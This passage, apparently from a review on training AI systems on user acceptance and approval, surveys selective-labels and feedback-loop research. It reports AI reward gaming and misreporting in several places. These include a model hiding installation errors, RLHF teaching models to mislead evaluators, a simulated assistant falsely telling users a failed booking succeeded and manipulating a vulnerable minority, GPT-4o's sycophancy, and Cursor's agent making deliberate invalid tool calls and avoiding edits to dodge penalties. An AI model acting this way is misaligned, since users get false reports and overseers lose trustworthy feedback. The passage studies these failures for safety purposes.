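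Most tests of such corrections are similarly limited. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) looked for methods tested with live users or over repeated rounds of retraining, and only 24 of 347 papers qualified. An earlier survey they cite found that 115 of 127 studies used fixed data and never updated the model. They also point to simulations in which a correction worked at first but failed after many rounds, so a good result on one fixed log is weak evidence that a correction will keep working in use.

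### Weighting corrects acceptance, not correctness

In the example with 1,000 cases, the corrected figure of 55% is the share of advice that users would accept. It could be accurate even if all of the accepted advice were wrong.

Weighting can make suppression bias worse. Suppose the advice in difficult cases is correct, and users reject it because they lack the skill to carry it out. Difficult cases account for 35 of the 125 overrides in the log (28%), but after weighting they count as 350 of 450 (78%). Training on the weighted log therefore gives these mistaken overrides much more influence on the model.

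Some errors in people's decisions are harmless. Joachims and colleagues prove that users can click on irrelevant results fairly often without changing which ranking comes out best, provided that they click more often on relevant ones and that both rates are the same at every position. In a simulation where almost 60% of clicks were on irrelevant results, the weighted model still beat the unweighted one. But the second condition fails if people think better of a result because it is at the top, which Joachims and colleagues call trust bias. An advisory system has the same problem if users accept advice unchecked more often in some kinds of case than in others.

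The log alone can't show whether the decisions were right, however we analyze it. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about diagnoses. When recorded diagnoses differ between patient groups, observational data can't show whether the groups differ in health or doctors diagnose them differently. Finding out may take a dedicated experiment.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

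Developers can use outcomes to measure whether advice was correct, but people's decisions determine which outcomes they can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, if a doctor accepts a system's recommendation to order a scan, the scan shows whether there was anything to find, but if the doctor overrides it, there is usually no result to show whether the advice was right.

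D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that made small loans. When loan officers approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment records showed whether the AI was right. When they refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there were no repayment records to check. A developer can therefore test whether a system is right to be stricter than people, but not whether it is right to be more lenient.

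Propensity weighting is a poor fit here because experts choose cases by predicting the outcome that the developer wants to know. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that developers can't assume every case has a reasonable chance of getting a label. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the propensity for those cases to be labeled is zero. One proposed solution is to record cases that experts consistently refuse as ones that would have turned out badly. This is sensible if the experts agree for good reasons, but it adds false labels to the data if they share a mistake, such as avoiding a heart failure drug they have never prescribed.

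Experts also know things that aren't in the log. A judge may release only one of two defendants with identical records because a relative has promised to bring him to court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this private information gives inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. The decision may also not be the expert's alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge may set bail at an amount the defendant can't pay, so who is released depends partly on who has money.

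The data often support only a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for settings where the decision-maker has unrecorded information. To give a single figure, it must assume that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The width of the range depends on how often the system disagrees with people on cases whose outcomes were never observed. If loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants and the AI would have approved 100 of those, the number of defaults among these 100 could be anything from 0 to 100.

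A randomised trial can still show whether people decide better with the advice than without it. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes this possible. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers who see the AI's advice and 1,000 to officers who don't. The officers with advice approve 650 loans, of which 590 are repaid, and the others approve 600, of which 540 are repaid. Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same number of applicants who would repay. The officers with advice therefore wrongly refused about 50 fewer of them, even though nobody knows how many either group wrongly refused in total.

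### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Without a trial, developers can use differences in leniency among decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which starts with the most lenient decision-makers because they leave the fewest outcomes unseen. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and removes the riskiest 20. The court already knows what the remaining 70 did. If 8 of them failed to return, the algorithm did better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

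The comparison is fair only if cases are assigned to judges at random, which makes the assignment much like an experiment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment as an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the decision. Hospitals may offer similar data where patients see whichever doctor is on duty and some doctors order many more tests than others.

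Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this idea to overrides in a large US city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. To evaluate the overrides, they needed to know how the algorithm would have done alone, including with defendants whom the judges had detained. They estimated this by extending the trend in misconduct rates across judges who released different shares of defendants. Suppose that among low-risk defendants, judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% see misconduct from 10%, 12% and 14% of those they release. Extending a straight line through these figures gives a misconduct rate of 16% if judges released everyone.

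They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. On average, overriding raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

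The estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges, where there are no data. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other curves, and with a version that extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for everyone else. These checks make the main finding fairly convincing for this city.

A developer would have needed outcomes to tell the two groups of judges apart. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, and they had similar years of experience. Singh and colleagues suggest using credentials and experience for first estimates of whose overrides to trust, but experience would not have helped with these judges.

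### Recommendations that vanish, and the cost of exploring

Selection bias becomes self-sustaining when a system uses the log to decide what to show next. Suppose a developer decides after ten showings whether to keep showing some new advice, using the 25% acceptance threshold from Cursor's simplified example. If users would accept the advice 40% of the time, there is a 17% chance that they accept it no more than twice in those ten showings. The estimated rate is then at most 20%, so the system stops showing the advice and collects no further decisions that could correct the estimate.

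The opposite mistake, keeping advice that users rarely accept, corrects itself. Advice with a true acceptance rate of 10% has a 7% chance of getting three or more acceptances in its first ten showings. If that happens, the system keeps showing it, users mostly reject it, and the estimate soon falls. Over time, a system that always follows its current estimates therefore drops the advice it wrongly kept but accumulates wrongly discarded advice.

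Suppression bias is especially likely to remove advice that is difficult to carry out. Singh and colleagues report that it made some recommendations gradually disappear from their own clinical deployment. Once the system stops showing a recommendation, the log can't record that clinicians have since learned the skill it requires.

The standard remedy is randomised exploration, in which the system occasionally shows advice that it would otherwise hide. If it does so 2% of the time, no propensity falls below 2% and no weight exceeds 50. The developer also knows the propensities exactly, since the software set them. For advice that could apply to 1,000 cases a month, this produces 20 decisions a month. After two months and 40 decisions, an acceptance rate of 40% would be about two standard errors above the 25% threshold, which is reasonable grounds for restoring the advice. For advice that applies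 to only 50 cases a month, collecting 40 decisions would take more than three years.

Exploration lowers the expected reward each time, because the system shows advice that it currently rates as worse. Joachims and colleagues object to randomising whole search rankings for this reason and prefer their small swap experiment. Developers can also reduce the loss by exploring mostly near the threshold. With Cursor's rewards, showing a suggestion with a 5% chance of acceptance loses four times as much reward on average as showing one with a 20% chance. But exploring this way keeps advice far below the threshold hidden, including any that the system has badly underestimated.

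In medicine, the potential harm depends on what the software randomises. Showing a doctor an extra reminder mainly takes up attention and adds to alert fatigue, since the doctor can still reject it. Replacing the system's best treatment recommendation with a random alternative could injure a patient whose doctor accepts it unchecked. Hiding a warning at random carries a similar risk. A hospital could reasonably limit exploration to options that its own experts consider about equally good, but it would then learn nothing about options they have wrongly ruled out.

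No court would release defendants at random to improve an algorithm, so developers in such fields depend on accidental variation in human decisions. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that noisy and inconsistent decisions are useful because they provide this variation. If a judge is unusually lenient one afternoon and releases someone they would normally detain, the court observes an outcome it would otherwise have missed. An advisory system that makes people's decisions more consistent will therefore also reduce the variation its developers can learn from.

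## Why the most accepted advice may not be the most correct

Even a log with no missing cases would record what people accepted, which can differ from what was correct. The acceptance rate depends on how often the advice is right, and on how people respond when it is right and when it is wrong:

P(accept) = P(accept if right) × P(right) + P(accept if wrong) × P(wrong)

Training on acceptance can raise the overall acceptance rate by making the advice correct more often, by getting people to accept more of the correct advice, or by getting them to accept more of the wrong advice.

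Suppose a developer is choosing between a model that gives its advice plainly and a less accurate one that sounds confident.

| | Plain advice | Confident advice |
|---|---|---|
| How often the advice is right | 90% | 80% |
| How often people accept it when it is right | 80% | 95% |
| How often people accept it when it is wrong | 20% | 80% |
| Cases where people accept correct advice | 72% | 76% |
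| Cases where people accept wrong advice | 2% | 16% |
| Acceptance rate | 74% | 92% |

Training on acceptance selects the confident model. Accepted errors rise from 2% to 16% of cases, while accepted correct advice rises by only four percentage points. The confident model could still be the better choice if the benefit of following correct advice were more than 3.5 times the harm of following wrong advice, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure either.

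By the same formula, acceptance would rise from 74% to 80% if the developer of the plain model eliminated all its errors. It would also rise to 80% if the model instead made its errors as convincing as its correct advice. Both changes would earn the same reward, but the second may be easier to learn.

People catch some errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and about five in six of the correct ones. At those rates, advice that is correct ten percentage points more often is accepted only 3.3 points more often. This gain shrinks further when people accept advice without examining it, because both rates move towards 100%.

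### Errors that people can't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves results about what RLHF can teach a system when the people giving feedback see only part of what it did. In the main example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can install the program normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can hide the error messages.

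Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 5, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with hidden errors is worth 0. But after a hidden failure the log contains nothing about the program, so the user may think the assistant never tried to install it. If a user who sees the empty log puts the chance of a hidden failure at only 20%, that outcome looks worth 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding errors then looks worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, which is more than the 0.5 for installing openly, so training selects it. Installing openly looks better only if the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

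The general result assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that people choose between them according to the logistic curve. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns how valuable the system's behaviour looks, not how valuable it is. For any policy, averaged over many tasks,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

When a policy looks best but isn't, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is best. People must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and they prove that at least one must occur. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons.

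"When Your AIs Deceive You" calls hiding errors deceptive inflation. In its example of overjustification, the assistant prints a long log that the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation worked. An advisory system could similarly add pages of justification to a simple recommendation.

A developer who knows what people can see, and what they conclude from it, can correct for some of this. In four small simulations, ordinary training never produced the best policy, while training that modelled the user's beliefs produced it in three, though one of those was by luck. The correction has limits because some feedback is ambiguous. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so people's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases.

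Showing people the evidence doesn't guarantee that they use it either. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians could see that patients recovered equally often whatever their classification, but they still treated the "sensitive" patients more often and judged the treatment more effective for them. This happened even when the treatment had no effect on anyone.

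### Persuasive presentation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) separately measured how presentation changes acceptance of right and wrong answers. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns of the table average the results for right and wrong answers.

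| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Overall agreement | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

Of the four versions, participants were most accurate with the one that showed sources without explanations, but they agreed with that version's advice the least. A developer who chose the version with the highest agreement would show explanations and no sources.

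Explanations persuaded participants whether or not they were true. Adding one roughly doubled participants' rating of how well Theta justified its answer, to about 5.5 out of 7, for both right and wrong answers. Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Training on agreement would therefore reward a model for removing contradictions from its explanations even if its answers stayed wrong.

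The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why participants agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when those answers were wrong. Theta was also far less accurate than most products. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had responded at the same rates, showing both an explanation and sources would have produced the highest agreement (79.6%) and the highest accuracy (74.2%). The conflict between acceptance and correctness is therefore worst when the adviser makes many plausible mistakes.

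### Easy advice and suppression bias

The advice people accept most often may be whatever they were already going to do. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that clinicians often prefer their own approach when a recommendation conflicts with their usual practice. A system that learned to predict each doctor's habits could have a very high acceptance rate without improving care.

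Advice can also be correct but hard to carry out, which is how suppression bias arises. In the heart failure example from Singh and colleagues, 70% of clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist because they lack the skill to start the drug themselves, so a system that counts every decision equally learns to prefer referral. The bias is most harmful for complex treatments that guidelines recommend but many clinicians hesitate to start, where good advice could also help most.

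Override rates at different levels of experience can help a developer detect the problem. In another of the paper's illustrations, experienced internists override the drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. If the recommendation were bad, you would expect the internists to override it often too. But money, as well as skill, may explain a referral, since a clinic that charges for each visit may earn more by referring the patient.

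Taking acceptance into account is sometimes reasonable. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) argues that a system should allow for people following its recommendations only some of the time. Suppose starting a drug is worth 10, a referral 5 and doing nothing 0, and clinicians who reject a recommendation do nothing. If 30% accept the drug recommendation, making it is worth 3 on average. If 90% accept a referral recommendation, making it is worth 4.5, so recommending the referral does more good.

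This argument depends on what people do when they override. In the heart failure example, clinicians who reject the drug refer the patient anyway, so recommending the drug has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. To make this comparison, a developer must estimate the value of an action separately from the chance that people accept it. A system trained on acceptance alone can't distinguish a bad treatment from a good one that clinicians need help with.

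Giving experts' decisions more weight can prevent suppression bias, but it also risks letting experts with outdated training outvote a correct majority. With the example weights used earlier for Singh and colleagues' method, 15 experts have 15 votes and 35 less experienced clinicians have 10.5. If the experts all trained when doctors preferred to delay the drug, and the less experienced clinicians follow the current guideline, the weighted vote favours the experts' mistake, whereas a simple count would have favoured the right answer by 35 to 15.

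Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and warn that the usual measures of success can miss it. They imagine an organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The system stops suggesting referrals, so overrides fall and the reward model's predictions look accurate, while the patients who needed a specialist get worse. To find the problem, a developer would have to compare the recommendations the system no longer makes with guidelines or with practice elsewhere.

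### Clicks, watch time and what users value

People accept advice before they know all its consequences. A programmer can accept a suggestion in a second and find a bug in it weeks later, and a viewer may regret an evening of videos only once it is over. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the viewer's case, with a platform whose goal is to make users happy but which observes only how long they stay.

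In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability *q*. The impulsive side takes another item with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. The authors call *p* the content's "moreishness". Let *v* be the average value of an item that the user still wants, and *W* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. For a user who decides to visit, the averages are

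session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those consumed on impulse afterwards.

Suppose *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. With no moreishness, an average session lasts 10 items and is worth 5 to the user. If the platform raises *p* to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items but its value falls to 1. If the platform instead finds content that holds the user's real interest for longer, so that 1/(1 − *q*) is 14, the session also lasts 14 items but is worth 7. The platform sees the same increase in session length in both cases.

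Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only the moreishness, the user gets exactly zero value when sessions are longest. In the example, this happens at 15 items, and with any more moreishness the user stops visiting. As the platform increased moreishness, engagement would climb steadily and then collapse. But if more moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and value rise together up to a point.

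*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

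Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. Users in the study liked the tweets the ranking selected only slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The gap between engagement and stated preference therefore depended on the kind of content, which an average over all tweets would not have shown.

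Stated preferences don't measure correctness either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. They had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with more tweets might avoid this.

ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Those users spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts, and by this measure some toxic posts made people worse off.

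Improving satisfaction doesn't always reduce engagement. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a short-video platform also trained its recommender on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a week-long randomised test, both reported satisfaction and watch time rose. A week is too short to rule out later regret, but the result is consistent with valuable content also holding people's attention.

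### When acceptance ranks advice correctly

Suppose people respond to two systems in the same way, accepting the same share of right advice from each and the same share of wrong advice. The difference between the systems' acceptance rates is then

(P(accept if right) − P(accept if wrong)) × the difference in P(right)

If people accept right advice more often than wrong advice, and respond to two systems in the same way, the system with the higher acceptance rate is also the more correct one. A developer can approximate these conditions by comparing models on the same kinds of cases and users, with the same presentation and similarly visible errors. In the example at the start of this section, the plain model's ten-point lead in correctness gave it only a six-point advantage in acceptance. People's different responses to the confident model gave that model a 24-point advantage, which reversed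 the ranking.

Some experts distinguish right advice from wrong quite well. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. The two differed in 499 cases. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 cases, and it was correct in 379 of those 395. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct in 33. In these cases of disagreement, they therefore accepted at least 84% of the AI's correct diagnoses and at most 33% of its wrong ones. With a gap that large, acceptance is a useful guide to which of two similar models is more accurate.

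The best-known evidence for acceptance as a proxy in coding comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who found in 2022 that Copilot users with higher acceptance rates tended to feel more productive. The correlation was 0.24, so acceptance rates account for only about 6% of the variation in how productive users felt. The researchers recommend acceptance for coarse monitoring and other methods for detailed questions. For example, a sudden fall in acceptance after an update is a good reason to investigate, but a two-point difference between models is weak evidence about which writes better code.

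Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested whether acceptance also predicts how fast people work. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, coding tasks with different AI models or with none. Programmers accepted 15% of the completions from GPT-3.5, 9% from the smaller CodeLlama model and 5% from the larger one. GPT-3.5 also saved the most time, 78 seconds per task across its completion and chat versions. But the larger CodeLlama model saved 64 seconds, while the smaller one slowed programmers by 10 seconds. Ranking the models by acceptance would therefore put the best one first but the other two in the wrong order. The groups were small, though, and neither the difference in acceptance between the CodeLlama models nor the larger one's time saving was statistically significant.

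Acceptance did match programmers' own reports of how helpful the models were, which fits the Copilot result. Programmers complained that the larger CodeLlama model's completions ignored their existing code or were in the wrong programming language, so they had good reasons to reject many of them. The completions they accepted from the larger model were more likely to still be in the code a minute later than those they accepted from the smaller one.

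## Models trained on approval: experiments and deployed systems

Acceptance rates correctly rank two finished models by accuracy if people respond to both models in the same way. Training on approval can break that condition because it may change how convincing a model is as well as how often it is right. Researchers have tested this with paid evaluators and simulated users, and several companies have described what happened when they trained models on customer feedback.

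### Evaluators who approved more and judged worse

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers had the correct answers to the questions and an average of 34 tests for each program, so they could measure correctness separately from approval.

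The training used automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a more general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study typically tried only two or three simple ones. This crude reward correlated better with people's verdicts (0.59) than the full set of tests did (0.49).

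Then 35 freelancers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether the output came from the trained or the untrained model. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for judging correctly. The last column of the table covers only cases where both models were wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Outputs that people misjudged, before and after | Wrong outputs that people passed, before and after |
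|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. If it didn't change at all, the rise in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in misjudgements. For programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, which is the entire rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8.

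The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they don't seem to have been careless. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. In the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model was correct more often, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

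A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the question-answering result. They examined the training code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to be right more often and can only learn to sound more convincing.

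Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They didn't repeat the human judging or the other two settings. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if faults like this explained most of the effect on programs.

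*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend withholding the passage from the reward model. They wanted to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That describes many users reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why the model giving the answers should lack the passage too. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training on approval can teach a model to mislead. The question-answering result mostly shows what happens when a model can't earn approval by being right.

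### Simulated users and a hidden booking failure

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied approval from users instead of evaluators. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They applied Kahneman-Tversky optimisation in repeated rounds, with each new version of the model producing the conversations for the next.

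The users fell into four groups: people who wanted support for a harmful habit, people unsure whether to try something harmful, people with political questions, and people who wanted to book something. At first the model behaved well, except in some of its advice to undecided users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use when users hoped it would and agreeing with their political opinions, however extreme.

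In the booking case, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk them out of the trip or kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book. Lang and colleagues had predicted much the same behavior from theory, in their example of an assistant that hides error messages.

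Williams and colleagues then changed the setting with harmful habits so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the other 98%. A model loses no reward by behaving well with the majority as long as it can tell the two groups apart, and here it could do so from the users' background descriptions. This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

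The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when these made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the harm harder to detect. The other safeguard was a second language model that removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking case it replaced one kind of deception with another. The model's replies no longer contained false claims about the booking, but they discouraged users from making one, for example with questions about whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. With harmful habits and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn the behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

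These results apply to real products only to the extent that real users resemble the simulated ones. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulation of undecided users is unrealistic, and argue that repeating the study on real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They also chose situations in which they expected bad behaviour to be rewarded. The experiments therefore show that training can produce harmful behaviour that earns approval, but not how often real users would approve of it.

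The booking result probably carries over best to deployed systems. The users missed the error because the product didn't show it to them, not because of their personalities. The simulated conversations ended after two exchanges, but a real traveller would eventually discover that there was no ticket. A complaint at that point would correct the training only if the developer linked it to the conversation that had received the thumbs-up.

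### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

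The company had tested the update before release on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Those tests compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the test was a poor check on that part of the training. Automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

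Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Several were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk before. The company weighed these impressions against the positive test results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

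Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own update, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, and OpenAI says memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. The case is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass ordinary user tests, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

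### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, mostly in simulated sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding tasks in environments that imitate the real product as closely as possible. Programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, so the company also trains on real use. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a comparison between groups of users, this training improved Composer 1.5 modestly. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and the faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

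Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One was to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the developers originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Failed attempts were therefore penalised, but invalid calls were not. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

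In the second exploit, Composer could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor Tab's rewards also favour doing nothing when acceptance is unlikely. That is sensible for Tab, which makes suggestions nobody has asked for, but Composer's users have asked for work. The share of Composer's responses with edits fell steeply. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

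Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely with real users but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. They add that raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want. That condition does not hold when the model is exploiting the reward.

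Their examples only partly support the argument. Both exploits left people without the work they had asked for, which is easy to notice, but the company found the drop in edits through its own monitoring. In the case of the broken calls, the developers had been discarding the examples that would have shown the failure. GPT-4o supports the argument better, because real use revealed within days what smaller tests had missed.

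Exploits that users can't see are harder to catch this way. Users won't report a failed booking they don't know about, and Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, which is too soon for many bugs to appear. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can also raise its score by leading users towards requests it handles well, for instance by suggesting an easy next task. Users may be happy with the results and never report a problem, even though they have stopped attempting the difficult tasks they came with.

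### Copilot's change of metric

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, which can favour short suggestions. Suppose one model suggests 10 characters at a time and users accept 40% of its suggestions, while another suggests 80 characters and users accept 25%. The first has the higher acceptance rate, but it yields an average of 4 accepted characters per suggestion shown, compared with 20 for the second.

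Counting only the characters that users accept and keep reverses that ranking, and it excludes text that users accept and later delete. In 2025, GitHub reported that a new model had raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If Copilot showed as many suggestions as before, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the file on average (1.20/1.12 = 1.07).

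Counting retained characters still gives every character equal weight. A wordy solution scores higher than an equivalent concise one, and a bug counts in full until someone finds it. GitHub had a related problem when an early version trained with reinforcement learning favoured longer completions and added too many comments, so it added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Counting retained characters would not have exposed this problem, because a harmless comment can stay in a file for years.

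Before releasing a model, GitHub also runs the completed code against tests, has a language model grade it, and asks its own developers and language experts to try competing models. The tests check whether the code works, which acceptance and retention can't measure, but only for the behaviour they cover.

### When feedback from real users helped

At OpenAI, the new signals weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. Projects that did better mostly either left final decisions to an evaluator other than approval or used feedback that included more than approval.

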